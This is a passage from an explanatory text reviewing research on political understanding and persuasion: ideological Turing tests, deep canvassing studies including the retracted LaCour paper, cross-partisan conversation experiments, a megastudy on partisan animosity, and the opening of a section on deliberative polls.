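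The choice of standard made a large difference on veganism, where vegans imitating meat-eaters passed 32 percent of the time by the absolute standard and 71 percent by the relative one. Meat-eaters were lukewarm even about reasons written by other meat-eaters, rating them 4.49 on average. Rounded, that sets the relative pass mark at 4, which means "neither agree nor disagree". Vegans can therefore pass the relative standard with an argument that meat-eaters don't agree with, but they can fail the absolute one because meat-eaters are lukewarm about their own side's reasons.

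Brand and colleagues conclude that people on all sides understand each other fairly well, but their procedure was somewhat generous. Many writers put sarcastic or insulting remarks into their imitations, and the researchers removed these before anyone rated the reasons, to avoid biasing the ratings. The ratings therefore measure whether people know the other side's reasons, not whether they can state them without sneering. Raters also judged whether they agreed with a reason, whereas Caplan's judges would try to spot the impostor.

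Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols ran a test closer to Caplan's version. In 2019, they asked 902 Americans to write at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican, and had half of them lie (*Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, Experimental History). Another 746 people, who earned a bonus for picking out the fakes, did no better than chance, even with statements supposedly from their own party.

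That result could mean that partisans know each other well or that the task was too easy. People hear the standard party positions all the time, and a 100-word statement doesn't require knowing much more than those. Nobody could ask follow-up questions, as they would in Caplan's chat room. The imitations were good enough to fool human readers, but one statistical model told real statements from fake ones about 70 percent of the time. Experimental History also mentions a study by Mike Yeomans in which people were poor at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare (the Affordable Care Act). Knowing what the other party believes may be easier than knowing why its members hold a particular view.

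### Does passing the test make people more open?

Brand and colleagues asked the Brexit and veganism writers what they thought of their opponents before they wrote any arguments. Those who later passed were more likely to think their opponents had good reasons, and less likely to think them ignorant or immoral. The difference was tiny for Brexit, where 41 percent of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38 percent of those who failed.

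The link looks much stronger for veganism, but only by the absolute standard. By that standard, 70 percent of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, against 44 percent of those who failed. By the relative standard, the figures were 58 and 56 percent. Most of the apparent link probably reflects which side people were on, since meat-eaters passed the absolute standard far more often than vegans and may also be less inclined to think their opponents immoral.

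Any remaining link could run in either direction. People who understand their opponents may judge them less harshly, or people who already respect their opponents may try harder to state their reasons well. People who often discussed the topic with opponents did not pass more often, though they should have if understanding came from contact. On veganism, those who had researched and discussed the topic most were less likely to pass by the absolute standard.

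Brand and colleagues did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, and the other experiments suggest that passing as a genuine holder of the opposite view has little to do with it. In Mastroianni's experiment, strong partisans imitated the other party just as well as weak partisans did. In the experiment by Gamba and colleagues, participants whom the judges took for genuine holders of the opposite view, or credited with the better argument, did not change their views more than the rest. Those who succeeded at both changed their views slightly less at first. Building the case seems to be what changed people's views there, even when their performance was unconvincing.

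Caplan himself went further, arguing that a position is less likely to be right if people can explain it correctly and still reject it, and more likely to be right if understanding it leads almost automatically to agreement. This would be a useful test if people came to understand positions at random, but people who study a view closely tend to be attracted to it already, and many who can explain both sides well have switched from one to the other. By Caplan's rule, a former socialist who can explain the case for socialism is evidence against it, and the same holds for a former libertarian and libertarianism, so applying the rule would require counting converts in both directions.

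## Why do some doorstep conversations change minds for months?

A voter talking to a canvasser can hear something new, unlike someone who only imagines another point of view. In deep canvassing, the canvasser also listens without judging and trades personal stories with the voter. Most trials have found small effects, but the effects were still there when researchers last checked, one to four and a half months later. When researchers tested the parts of the method separately, the part they had first credited with the effects turned out not to be necessary.

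### The conversation, stage by stage

Kalla and Broockman (2020), in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, describe a script that local organizations in Tennessee and California used in 2018 to talk with voters about unauthorized immigrants. The conversation lasted about ten minutes and went roughly as follows:

1. The canvasser knocks unannounced, asks the voter's opinion on an immigration policy, and asks what considerations the voter sees on each side.
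2. The two talk about immigrants they have known. Canvassers who are immigrants can tell their own story.
3. The canvasser asks the voter to describe a time when someone showed them compassion when they really needed it. The training put the most weight on this question.
4. The canvasser asks what the voter makes of these stories, hoping that the voter will say something aloud that conflicts with the opinion they gave at the start.
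5. The canvasser addresses common misconceptions and explains why they support the policy.
6. The canvasser asks whether the conversation changed the voter's mind, and why.

Throughout, canvassers show interest in the voter's views and don't express disapproval, even of hostile remarks.

Suppose a retired nurse tells the canvasser that she opposes legal status for unauthorized immigrants, then describes a neighbor who drove her to the hospital every day while her husband was dying. The canvasser talks about an aunt who was too frightened of deportation to call an ambulance, and asks the nurse what she thinks. She may answer that nobody should be afraid to call an ambulance. She reached this conclusion herself, based on something she has valued for years, so it is harder for her to dismiss than a statistic from a stranger. She is like Dan in the earlier gun-control example when he thinks of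 the burglar, rather than when he has to speak for the campaigner.

Kalla and Broockman argue that people resist persuasion to protect their self-image. Changing their minds can mean admitting a mistake or feel like giving in to manipulation. Explicit arguments also prompt counterarguments. A voter who hears that immigrants are a small share of the population can answer that they still compete for jobs, but will find it harder to argue with someone's story about their aunt. The voter also has less to defend if the canvasser shows no sign of condemning them.

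The canvassers had rehearsed the stages of these conversations, which may look like ordinary chats. The organizations prepared for about two months, including six weeks testing questions on voters outside the study. They dropped a question about a time when voters had shown compassion to someone else, because canvassers felt it produced less understanding of what immigrants go through.

### The retracted study and the Miami experiment

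Deep canvassing first became famous through a study that *Science* later retracted. *When contact changes minds* (LaCour and Green, 2014) reported an experiment with 972 voters in which 22 gay and 19 straight canvassers talked about same-sex marriage. The paper reported that both groups had large effects at first. As the Associated Press (2015) summarized it, voters who had talked to straight canvassers returned to their old views within a few weeks, while the change produced by gay canvassers lasted at least nine months. The study made headlines, collected in Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study*, and gay rights campaigners in other countries used it as a template.

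Doubts began when Broockman and Kalla, two graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to launch a similar study. With Peter Aronow, they wrote up the statistical irregularities in LaCour's data. In May 2015, McNutt announced in *Editorial retraction* that *Science* was withdrawing the paper with Green's agreement. LaCour had claimed to pay people for taking the surveys, but his lawyer confirmed that he had not. The paper also named funders that had not funded it. LaCour did not produce the original survey data, so nobody could check the results independently, and he did not agree to the retraction. According to PBS's *Face to face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice study says*, he denied the claims against him but said he had no proof because the original data no longer existed.

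Broockman and Kalla told Retraction Watch in *Science advances incrementally* (2016) that the retraction had removed the evidence for the idea that such conversations could change attitudes, but had not disproved it. They already had their own experiment under way in Miami. The canvassers came from SAVE, a local gay and transgender rights organization, and from the Los Angeles LGBT Center, whose canvassing LaCour had claimed to study. The county had passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination in December 2014, and the two organizations feared a backlash.

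To learn whether a conversation has lasting effects, researchers need to survey voters without reminding them of it, because voters might otherwise give friendlier answers to please a canvasser they liked. Broockman and Kalla wrote to 68,378 registered voters, inviting them to take an online survey that didn't mention canvassing. They randomly assigned the 1,825 who responded, by household, to a conversation about transgender people or one about recycling, and 501 came to the door. They surveyed these voters again after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months, and 385 answered the last survey. Each survey included dozens of unrelated questions, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had connected the surveys with the visit.

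Voters who had talked about transgender people were more accepting of them in all four surveys. The effect held among both Democrats and Republicans. Both the 15 transgender canvassers and the 41 others produced it, whereas LaCour and Green had claimed that only canvassers from the affected group had a lasting effect.

The evidence is weaker on the anti-discrimination law. The two groups supported the law equally in the first two surveys. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know what "transgender" meant, so they added a definition to the question from the six-week survey onward. Voters who had talked about transgender people then supported the law 0.36 points more than the recycling group, on a scale from −3 to 3. The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published t-statistic, runs from about 0.04 to 0.68. The researchers had registered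 their explanation before the six-week survey, which counts in their favor, but they changed the question after getting two null results.

They also showed people a campaign-style advertisement attacking such laws. Support fell in both groups, but the difference between them remained. By three months the advertisement's effect had faded, and the canvassed voters were still 0.30 points more supportive, though the interval around that estimate just reaches zero.

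Broockman and Kalla designed the conversation around voters' memories of being judged, but they acknowledged they could not be sure this was what worked. The canvassers also explained who transgender people are, showed a video with arguments on both sides, and listened politely for ten minutes.

### What happens without the stories?

Kalla and Broockman's 2020 paper reports three larger experiments, in which 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters in seven places. In the first, on immigration, the researchers randomly assigned voters to three groups. One group had the full conversation. Another had a shortened version that kept the opening questions, the corrections and the arguments but left out the stories, so it resembled an ordinary political canvass. The third had a one-minute conversation about something else.

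The second experiment, on attitudes toward transgender people, compared two versions of the conversation. In one, canvassers and voters exchanged stories and watched a video on the canvasser's phone. In the video, a transgender woman describes how a restaurant manager tried to make her use the men's restroom and other customers stepped in. In the other, canvassers showed and discussed the video but did not tell their own stories or ask for the voter's. The third experiment tested the exchange of stories by telephone.

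The table shows effects in standard deviations, compared with voters who had an unrelated conversation and averaged over all follow-up surveys. Conversation length is the average for everyone who answered the door or phone, including people who ended the conversation early.

| Conversation | Average length | Support for inclusive policies | Reduction in prejudice | Last follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
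| Immigration, with stories | 11 minutes | 0.09 | 0.07 | about 4.5 months |
| Immigration, without stories | 5 minutes | not distinguishable from zero | not distinguishable from zero | about 4.5 months |
| Transgender people, exchanged stories and video | 10.5 minutes | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, video story only | 7.7 minutes | 0.07 | 0.09 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, exchanged stories by phone | 6.6 minutes | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1 month |

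The first two rows provide the best evidence that stories matter, because canvassers from the same organizations made the same arguments in both versions. The full conversation had a larger effect than the shortened one, by 0.06 on policy and 0.05 on prejudice, and both differences were statistically significant. The full conversation's effect on policy was 0.09, so the shortened one may still have had an effect of about 0.03, but the experiment was too small to distinguish that from zero.

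The full conversation was also twice as long. Kalla and Broockman reply that the longer version did no better in the second experiment, and that filling the time with extra arguments would have made the comparison unfair in another way. This is reasonable, but some of the gain may still have come from spending more time with a friendly visitor.

The immigration conversations took place from August to October 2018, when Donald Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants approaching the border. Even so, their effects were still detectable in the new year, including among Republicans. In the other two experiments, the effects were about the same size after researchers showed people an opposing advertisement.

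Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that these effects are small. One outcome they measured was support for legal status for people who were brought to the country illegally as children and finished high school there. Strong support was 4.7 percentage points higher among voters assigned to the full conversation, or about one extra strong supporter for every 21 people who came to the door. At that rate, gaining 1,000 strong supporters would take about 21,000 opened doors and 3,900 hours of conversation, not counting walking time and unanswered doors. These figures include people who shut the door early, so the effect on those who talked would be larger. Kalla and Broockman also point out that most other door-to-door persuasion programs have no detectable effect.

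The later door-to-door conversations about transgender people were about half as effective as the ones in Miami. Kalla and Broockman had predicted a weaker result because the Miami canvassers had much more experience, while the later organizations were new to the method. Chance may also explain the difference, because the Miami study had only 501 participants, and a small first study is more likely to make headlines if chance has inflated its result. Larger repetitions then tend to find smaller effects.

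### Which story does the work?

The full conversations combined several kinds of story, and the voter told some of them. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman separated three ingredients:

- **Analogic perspective-taking:** The voter recalls an experience of their own that resembles what the other group goes through, such as being judged for being different.
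- **Vicarious perspective-giving:** The voter tells a story about a member of the group whom they know.
- **Perspective-getting:** The voter hears about the experiences of a member of the group.

In three field studies, they varied which of these ingredients the conversations included. Leaving out the prompts for the first two did not weaken the effect, and conversations with only perspective-getting durably reduced prejudice. Perspective-getting also consistently reduced prejudice in a survey experiment.

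In the Miami experiment, hearing about a transgender person's life seems to have been enough to change voters' minds. The canvassers also spent much of their effort getting voters to use their own memories, because laboratory research suggested that effortful thinking makes attitude change last. Voters may enjoy telling such stories, and this may keep them talking, but the nurse in the example might have changed her views just as much if the canvasser had told her about the aunt and never asked about her husband's illness.

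Perspective-taking on its own also did poorly when researchers tried it in online surveys. *Antidiscrimination Interventions, Political Ads on Transgender Rights, and Public Opinion* reports that in one experiment by Kalla and Broockman, people took the perspective of someone in a photograph and did not change their attitudes. Another team had people read about refugees and then consider how they would answer the questions if they were refugees, and their attitudes didn't change either. People can refuse the exercise or do it halfheartedly, and researchers can't easily tell. Longer exercises may do better. Kalla and Broockman mention that an online exercise by Simonovits, Kezdi and Kardos (2018), in which Hungarians took someone else's perspective, reduced ethnic prejudice by more than their own conversations did.

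The result agrees with what Eyal and colleagues found about accuracy, since in both cases hearing from someone did more than imagining their perspective. But the canvassing trials measured prejudice and policy support, so they don't show whether voters came to understand immigrants or transgender people more accurately. One vivid story can make someone kinder without making them better informed, particularly if the person in it is unusual.

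None of this fully explains why the effects last. Kalla and Broockman did not test whether listening without judgment would work without the stories, or whether the last stage, in which voters say how their views have changed, helps them remember. Perhaps a person's story is easy to recall when the subject comes up again, whereas a good mood passes. This is a guess, but if it is right, the stories should still affect voters after they have forgotten the canvasser.

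### Where the method did little

Kalla and Broockman warn that some stories will fail on some topics, citing an experiment in which stories told in door-to-door conversations about abortion did not persuade people. They also leave open whether the method would work on an issue like climate change, where few people have a relevant personal story.

*Analogic perspective taking and attitudes toward political organizations* (2021) describes a survey experiment with a teachers' union that tested this idea. Some participants exchanged stories, while others only heard one. Exchanging stories improved attitudes toward the union, but both versions had mixed effects on policy views. Exchanging stories was not always better than hearing one, which fits the later finding about perspective-getting.

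People who hear a story about one teacher may feel warmer toward teachers without learning much about collective bargaining. This may be why the method works better on questions such as whether a transgender person should be protected from losing a job, where sympathy for the person leads fairly directly to support for the policy. On abortion, sympathy can lead to either side, depending on whom the listener feels it for.

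The 2020 experiments measured what people said in surveys, not how they voted or how they treated immigrants and transgender people they met. Kalla and Broockman also see a tension with other research, in which making people expect disapproval for prejudiced behavior reduced the behavior without changing their attitudes. A canvasser who lets a hostile remark pass may help change the voter's mind, but may also suggest that such remarks are acceptable.

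### Effects on the canvassers

A canvasser who tells a voter about an immigrant also hears about the voter. In *Voter Outreach Campaigns Can Reduce Affective Polarization among Implementing Political Activists*, Kalla and Broockman studied how this affects the activists. They followed three real campaigns, two of them about immigration, in which activists tried to persuade voters with opposing views.

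The activists' partisan animosity fell. According to the preprint's abstract, quoted in Mark Pack's *Canvassing*, the reduction was large enough to reverse more than a decade's increase in affective polarization. There were good reasons to expect the activists to become more hostile, since a campaign is a competition and Lowe's cricket players seem to have got on worse with the castes they played against. But the activists' written comments suggested that hearing voters' stories had led them to see supporters of the other party as individuals.

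This is encouraging, because political activists tend to be more influential than ordinary voters and are unlikely to sign up for a program to reduce their hostility. But the samples were small. In one of the immigration campaigns, 26 activists took a survey before canvassing, and 23 of them took another afterwards. They had about six of these conversations each, nearly half of them with Republicans or conservatives. The second survey came a median of 23 days after an activist's last conversation, so the change was more than a passing mood.

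All of these activists had the training and the conversations, so the study compares the same people before and after, and outside events could account for some of the difference. The second survey in that campaign took place in the last week of March 2020, as much of the United States was shutting down because of COVID, which could have made people feel better or worse about their opponents. Animosity also fell in the other campaigns, which makes a coincidence less likely. Mark Pack, a British political blogger, adds that the evidence comes only from long conversations in the United States, which has its own kind of polarization. It probably doesn't apply to canvassers who just ask how someone intends to vote and move on.

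### A one-sided conversation

In deep canvassing, which is sometimes described as an open exchange of views, the canvasser listens but has also come to persuade. The canvasser has a script, training and a policy goal, while the voter has not prepared for the conversation. The conversation counts as a success if the voter moves toward the canvasser's position. The researchers did not set out to measure whether canvassers changed their minds about immigration, so the fall in canvassers' hostility does not mean that both sides moved toward each other's opinions.

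Among voters, the conversations reduced prejudice against immigrants or transgender people, the groups the disagreement was about. The experiments on voters don't show that conservatives came to think better of liberals. Voters' positions shifted and the shift lasted, but hostility between the parties is known to have fallen only among the activists.

Kalla and Broockman ask what would happen if both sides of an issue canvassed this way. The effects on policy opinions might cancel out, though they suggest that people might still become more tolerant of those who disagree with them. Either side can use the technique. A family whose son was killed by a drunk driver who was in the country illegally also has a story, and a voter might find it just as hard to argue with. If stories work partly because people don't argue back, then being moved by one is weak evidence that the position it supports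 is right.

The topics may also have made persuasion easier. Broockman and Kalla acknowledge that attitudes toward transgender people may be less entrenched than attitudes toward other groups, and suspected that some of the Miami voters did not know the word "transgender". Most voters have a feeling about a group and a few reasons for it, rather than a detailed theory. An economist who opposes more immigration because of her own estimates of its effect on wages could hear the same story, sympathize with the aunt, and have no reason to change her estimates.

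## What do conversations between political opponents achieve?

When two ordinary supporters of opposing parties talk, neither has a canvasser's training, and each can influence the other. American organizations such as Braver Angels and Living Room Conversations arrange these conversations and encourage people to discuss their disagreements. In experiments, such conversations make people less hostile, mainly when the two find something to agree on, but the hostility usually returns within weeks. People rarely change their positions.

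### Strangers on a video call

Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired Democrats with Republicans for unmoderated ten-minute video calls. Participants had signed up for a survey that included a call with a stranger, and the invitation did not mention politics. Software matched each person with a waiting supporter of the other party and gave the pair a topic.

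In the first experiment, in 2021, all 478 participants discussed the same question, "What does the 'perfect day' look like to you?", which psychologists use to help strangers get to know each other. Everyone's partner supported the other party, but the researchers told only the treatment group this. The experiment therefore tests the effect of knowing that a friendly stranger is an opponent, rather than the effect of talking to one. This knowledge matters because someone who doesn't know that her pleasant partner votes Republican has no reason to think better of Republicans.

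Right after the call, people who knew their partner supported the other party were 9 degrees warmer (0.34 standard deviations) toward that party's voters on the feeling thermometer than people who didn't, enough to reverse about two decades of rising animosity. They were also more likely to think that the other party's voters respected theirs. Their warmth toward their own party did not change. Canvassers in Miami achieved a similar gain of 10 points, which lasted at least three months. But when Santoro and Broockman surveyed participants again, a median of 84 days after the call, the difference between the groups was close to zero (−0.02 standard deviations).

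Santoro and Broockman found that even on the day, the call had no clear effect on policy views, support for cooperation between the parties, or willingness to abandon a candidate who violated democratic norms. Many researchers had hoped that warmer feelings would improve such attitudes. Santoro and Broockman suggest that this didn't happen because people distinguish a party's voters from its politicians, and the calls improved feelings only toward the voters.

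Their second experiment, with 338 people recruited mostly through Facebook advertisements, tested whether the topic mattered. They repeated the two original conditions and added two political ones, in which partners explained either what they liked about their own party or what they disliked about the opposing party. Talking about a perfect day raised warmth by 0.41 standard deviations. Neither political topic had a clear effect, and the two together did significantly worse than the perfect-day conversation.

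People who explained what they liked about their own party felt much less listened to, by 0.67 standard deviations. Calls in which people complained about the other party lasted a median of 17.9 minutes, compared with about 13.5 for the others, and afterwards people rated cross-party dialogue as more important. Their policy views also moved toward the other party by 0.17 standard deviations, though this result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Santoro and Broockman listened to recordings and heard many people agree with criticisms of their own party. A prompt that invites hostility may therefore have brought out agreement. But people were also less likely to go through with a call on this topic, so those who did may have been unusually open.

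Santoro and Broockman cannot say whether disagreement itself spoiled the political calls or whether thinking about party loyalty was enough. They chose loyalty as the topic because it was the only thing they knew the partners differed on. Ordinary Democrats and Republicans often agree on particular issues, so a call about gun laws might have gone better. The participants were also unusually willing to talk to a stranger by video.

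### Talking about the issues

In *We Need to Talk* (2021), Matthew Levendusky and Dominik Stecula used groups instead of pairs. Groups of Democrats and Republicans read and discussed an article about how much the two parties' supporters have in common, while other groups did the same with a non-political topic. The mixed groups liked the other party better, and the effect lasted at least a week. Santoro and Broockman point out that the article itself may have caused some of the effect. They describe the results in terms of feelings between the parties, not positions, and a group that discusses common ground has few differences to narrow.

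Erin Rossiter had Democrats and Republicans talk by text. Santoro and Broockman describe hers as the only earlier study of cross-party conversation on its own. They say their study added long-run effects and attitudes about democracy, a category in which they include policy views. Rossiter's evidence, too, is about feelings.

Combs and colleagues (2023) paid Republicans and Democrats to discuss a contentious policy issue on an anonymous mobile chat platform they had built. Participants who chatted became less polarized than people who wrote an essay on the same prompts. De Jong (2024), in *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters*, notes doubts that brief, one-to-one discussions can change opinions and cites this study as a possible exception.

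De Jong's own experiment is the most informative about real disagreement. He matched 582 Labour and Conservative voters in Britain for anonymous ten-minute text chats about immigration or economic redistribution. Throughout the chat, each person could see the other's party and position on the issue. He randomly assigned people to answer questions about the other party either before the chat, as the control group, or after it.

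After the chat, sympathy for the other party's voters was 1.19 points higher on an 11-point scale, or 0.43 standard deviations. Willingness to discuss politics with them also rose 1.19 points. Opinions on the issue moved 0.03 points toward the other side on a five-point scale, with a confidence interval of −0.13 to 0.20, so any shift was small.

Before the chat began, but after learning that their partner would see their opinion, Conservatives gave answers 0.37 points more moderate than those they had given in private a few days earlier. The difference was largest among those about to discuss immigration. De Jong suspects that they wanted to avoid an argument. A researcher who compared private answers before a conversation with public answers during it could mistake this politeness for persuasion.

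Because de Jong assigned partners at random, he could also test whether the chats worked when partners disagreed more. The gain in sympathy shrank by about 0.32 points for each step between partners on the five-point opinion scale, and seemed to disappear at a distance of about two and a half steps. The trend is only just significant (P = 0.045), but the transcripts are consistent with it. People expressed only agreement in 49 percent of the chats, disagreed but found common ground in 27 percent, and only disagreed in the other 24 percent. Sympathy rose in the first two groups but not in the third.

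Political conversation reduced hostility in Britain largely because participants turned out to agree on so much, which helps to reconcile de Jong's findings with those of Santoro and Broockman. About 18 percent of participants wrote that they had expected a more extreme opponent or a nastier discussion and were pleasantly surprised. People whose views really are far apart can't be pleasantly surprised by each other's opinions in this way, though they may still find each other more civil than they expected.

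Right after the chat, the gain in willingness to discuss politics did not detectably depend on how far apart the partners were. Two or three weeks later, the increase in sympathy had disappeared, but people were on average still 0.53 points more willing to discuss politics with the other side. This later result needs some caution because everyone had taken part in a chat by then, so de Jong had to compare the later answers with the control group's answers from weeks before, and British politics was in turmoil at the time.

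Positions moved surprisingly little. In the experiments on written arguments, people on both sides updated in parallel because they read the same evidence. In a cross-party conversation, each person hears the other side's case, as would be needed for their positions to converge. But ten minutes of typing leaves room for only a few arguments, made by amateurs, and in half of de Jong's chats nobody voiced any disagreement. People can like an opponent better after learning one good thing about him, but they would probably need to learn something about immigration to change their minds about it.

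### Twenty-five short treatments

Conversations are also difficult to arrange. In Santoro and Broockman's first experiment, 986 people entered the waiting room and fewer than half reached a conversation. Many researchers have therefore looked for treatments that fit inside an online survey. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) compared 25 of them in a single experiment on 32,059 Americans. The researchers had invited ideas from anyone, received 252 and picked the most promising with the help of 29 experts.

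They measured animosity with the feeling thermometer and with a choice about how to divide 50 cents with a stranger from the other party, then averaged the two results on a 100-point scale. People in the control group gave the stranger 17.6 cents on average. The table shows how some of the treatments changed animosity. Negative numbers mean a decrease.

| What participants saw or did | Change in animosity (points) |
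|---|---|
| Watched political opponents bond despite their disagreements | −10.5 |
| Read that most people in both parties belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of conflict | −10.2 |
| Read that both parties share an American identity | −9.2 |
| Watched people from varied backgrounds talk about what others miss about them | −9.0 |
| Read that everyone shares the same moral foundations but applies them differently | −5.1 |
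| Saw how much the parties' supporters agree on eight policies | −3.4 |
| Read about the suffering that led an opponent to hold a view | −2.1 |
| Answered political questions as if born into different circumstances | −1.8 |
| Read that nonviolent protest works better than violence | −0.9 (not significant) |
| Read that their own party will dominate politics | +0.6 (not significant) |

Twenty-three of the 25 treatments reduced animosity, and the average reduction across all 25 was 5.0 points. Academics in a forecasting contest had predicted that only 47 percent of the treatments would work, according to a 2022 draft, *Megastudy Identifying Successful Interventions to Strengthen Americans’ Democratic Attitudes*.

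*Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* describes the most effective treatment, a beer company's commercial that viewers can't tell is an advertisement. Six people state their views on subjects such as feminism and climate change, and then pairs who disagree strongly, but don't know it, build a piece of furniture together. Each then watches the other's statement and can leave or stay and talk over a beer. All three pairs stay. This four-and-a-half-minute film reduced animosity about as much as Santoro and Broockman's video calls did, although the measures and control groups differ. If the comparison holds, seeing that an opponent is decent company may be enough to make people feel warmer, even without exchanging views with one.

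Treatments that explained why opponents hold their views did much less. One had participants answer questions as if they had been born into other circumstances, which is a form of perspective-taking. Another had them read about an opponent's suffering, which is close to perspective-getting. Neither reduced animosity by much more than 2 points. Kalla and Broockman's canvassers got lasting results with personal stories, but those stories were about immigrants and transgender people. In the megastudy, the story explained a political opinion that the reader disliked, such as support for gun control, and the reader may have still disliked that opinion afterward.

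The effects on other attitudes were weaker and sometimes harmful. Six treatments reduced support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election. The most effective, which told people how little support such practices had in the other party, reduced it by 5.8 points. Five treatments reduced support for partisan violence, by 2.8 points at most. Four increased support for undemocratic practices, and three of these, including the one about the exhausted majority, had reduced animosity. A video about countries where democracy had collapsed reduced support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points but raised support for violence by 2.3 points, mainly among the most conservative Republicans.

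Voelkel and colleagues used these mixed results to test whether animosity drives antidemocratic attitudes. If it does, the treatments that reduce animosity most should also reduce support for violence most. Across the 25 treatments, the correlation between the two effects was −0.02, so a treatment's effect on animosity did not predict its effect on support for violence. Academics and practitioners had forecast correlations of about 0.5. The correlation between effects on animosity and effects on support for undemocratic practices was 0.25. None of the megastudy's eight outcomes measured policy positions, so it provides no evidence on whether any treatment brought the parties' views closer together.

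### How quickly the hostility returns

About two weeks later, Voelkel and colleagues surveyed 8,644 people from the control group and from ten treatments that had reduced animosity, including the seven most effective. Six of the ten treatments still had a detectable effect, but on average only 32 percent of the original reduction remained.

*Why Depolarization is Hard*, by Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, pooled 77 treatments from earlier studies and found worse results. The treatments included corrections of mistaken beliefs about the other party, conversations with opponents, and calls for civility from party leaders. According to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), 75 percent of the reduction in animosity was gone after one week, so an average shift of 5.4 points would have fallen to about 1.4. Even the original shift is smaller than the rise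 in animosity between the 2016 and 2020 elections, which the researchers put at 7 percent.

The remaining effect in the megastudy looks larger probably because Voelkel and colleagues mostly followed up their most effective treatments. Neither result is encouraging for anyone who wants a few minutes' work to produce lasting change.

Holliday and colleagues ran two new experiments to test whether more treatment would reduce animosity further or for longer. In one, with 3,500 people, some received several treatments in one sitting. If the effects added up, three average treatments would have reduced animosity by about 16 points. In the other, with more than 5,000 people, some received a treatment again later. Neither approach produced substantially larger or longer-lasting reductions. This may be because the treatments all give people much the same idea, that opponents are more reasonable than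 they seemed, and hearing it once works about as well as hearing it repeatedly.

The question is still open, however. *Durably reducing partisan animosity through multiple scalable treatments* reports a lasting reduction in partisan animosity from an experiment that gave people three brief treatments and followed them over time. The treatments showed members of the two parties getting on well, accurate information about each side's views, and similarities between the parties. The experiment also looked at feelings toward opponents whom participants knew personally, who may be harder to forget than "Democrats" or "Republicans" in general.

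Keskintürk (2025), in *Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity*, explains the decay by arguing that a short treatment briefly changes which considerations come to mind when people answer a survey, without changing their attitudes. For example, someone who has just watched two opponents share a beer thinks of them when she sees the thermometer question, but a week later she thinks of whoever was on the news. Keskintürk adds that people's political attitudes tend to form early and stay close to a personal baseline.

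This explanation fits the fading of warmth, but it is too strong as a claim about experiments in general. Eight minutes with a chatbot weakened conspiracy beliefs for two months, and doorstep conversations shifted attitudes toward immigrants for more than four. Santoro and Broockman suggest more narrowly that the warmth faded because their calls gave people no new information to think hard about, and because people then went back to the same friends, news and arguments that had made them hostile. A person who learns that a conspiracy theory rests on a faked photograph may go months without meeting a reason to doubt the correction, whereas most voters meet a reason to resent the other party every day.

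Westwood told Dartmouth that any attempt to change individuals is up against "a powerful, unending tide" as long as outrage wins votes and viewers. He and his colleagues want researchers to pay more attention to politicians' behavior and incentives. They found that the effects of small treatments don't last, which is consistent with this view, but they did not test whether changing those incentives would work better.

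### The case for longer dialogue

People who organize cross-party dialogue can reply that most of this evidence isn't about dialogue. One of the megastudy's organizers explained in the Niskanen Center's *How to Reduce Partisan Animosity* that a treatment had to fit into a survey and take less than eight minutes. A dialogue group that meets every month could not have entered. Voelkel and colleagues say they wanted to learn which general strategies work so that others could build on them, and were not looking for a single online exposure that would produce large, lasting change.

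Holliday and his colleagues largely accept the point. According to Dartmouth, they consider interventions built on genuine dialogue the most effective tool available, although these are hard to scale and need long-term investment. Santoro and Broockman likewise say their results don't show what repeated meetings or a skilled moderator would achieve. Deliberative polls, which have moderators and last for days, provide separate evidence.

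If one pleasant chat makes people more willing to have another, as de Jong's finding suggests, a short conversation might be useful as the first of several, even though the warmth it creates fades. His platform drew 334,000 visits in the five weeks before the 2021 Dutch election, so finding people for a first chat may not be hard, but he did not test whether they come back.

The evidence on longer contact is thin and mixed. Kalla and Broockman's activists had about six long conversations each and were still less hostile weeks later, but that study had no control group. Norwegian soldiers who shared rooms for eight weeks, far more contact than any dialogue program offers, showed little lasting change in prejudice. The people who need such programs most are also the least likely to keep attending. A fair trial would have to randomly assign people to months of meetings and include those who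 dropped out in the results.

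## Does organized deliberation bring people closer together or push them apart?

Since the 1990s, political scientists have organized deliberations, in which ordinary citizens spend days together weighing the reasons for and against a few policies. The results depend heavily on who talks with whom. In Dallas, Democrats and Republicans who spent a long weekend talking in mixed groups ended up closer on most of the issues that had divided them. In Colorado, liberals and conservatives who talked only with their own side ended up further apart.

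### How a deliberative poll works

The best-studied format is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. It adds a long discussion to an ordinary opinion poll:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of the public and ask for people's opinions before they have seen any material.
2. Participants get a briefing with the main arguments for and against each proposal. A committee of people with opposing views checks it for balance.
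3. The organizers bring everyone to one place, usually for a long weekend, and assign them at random to small groups. A trained moderator makes sure the group covers the arguments on both sides, and gives no hint of their own view.
4. Each group agrees on questions, which its members put to a panel of experts who disagree with each other.
5. Participants answer the original questionnaire again, in private.
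6. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without the briefing or the discussions.

A deliberative poll is meant to give people a reason to think. One voter among millions gains little by studying trade policy, but in a group of 13 her opinion matters, and the others may ask her to explain it. Organizers of citizens' juries and citizens' assemblies also gather ordinary people, but ask them to agree on a recommendation. Participants in a deliberative poll don't vote or reach a joint verdict, so researchers can see what each person thinks at the end.

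### A weekend in Dallas

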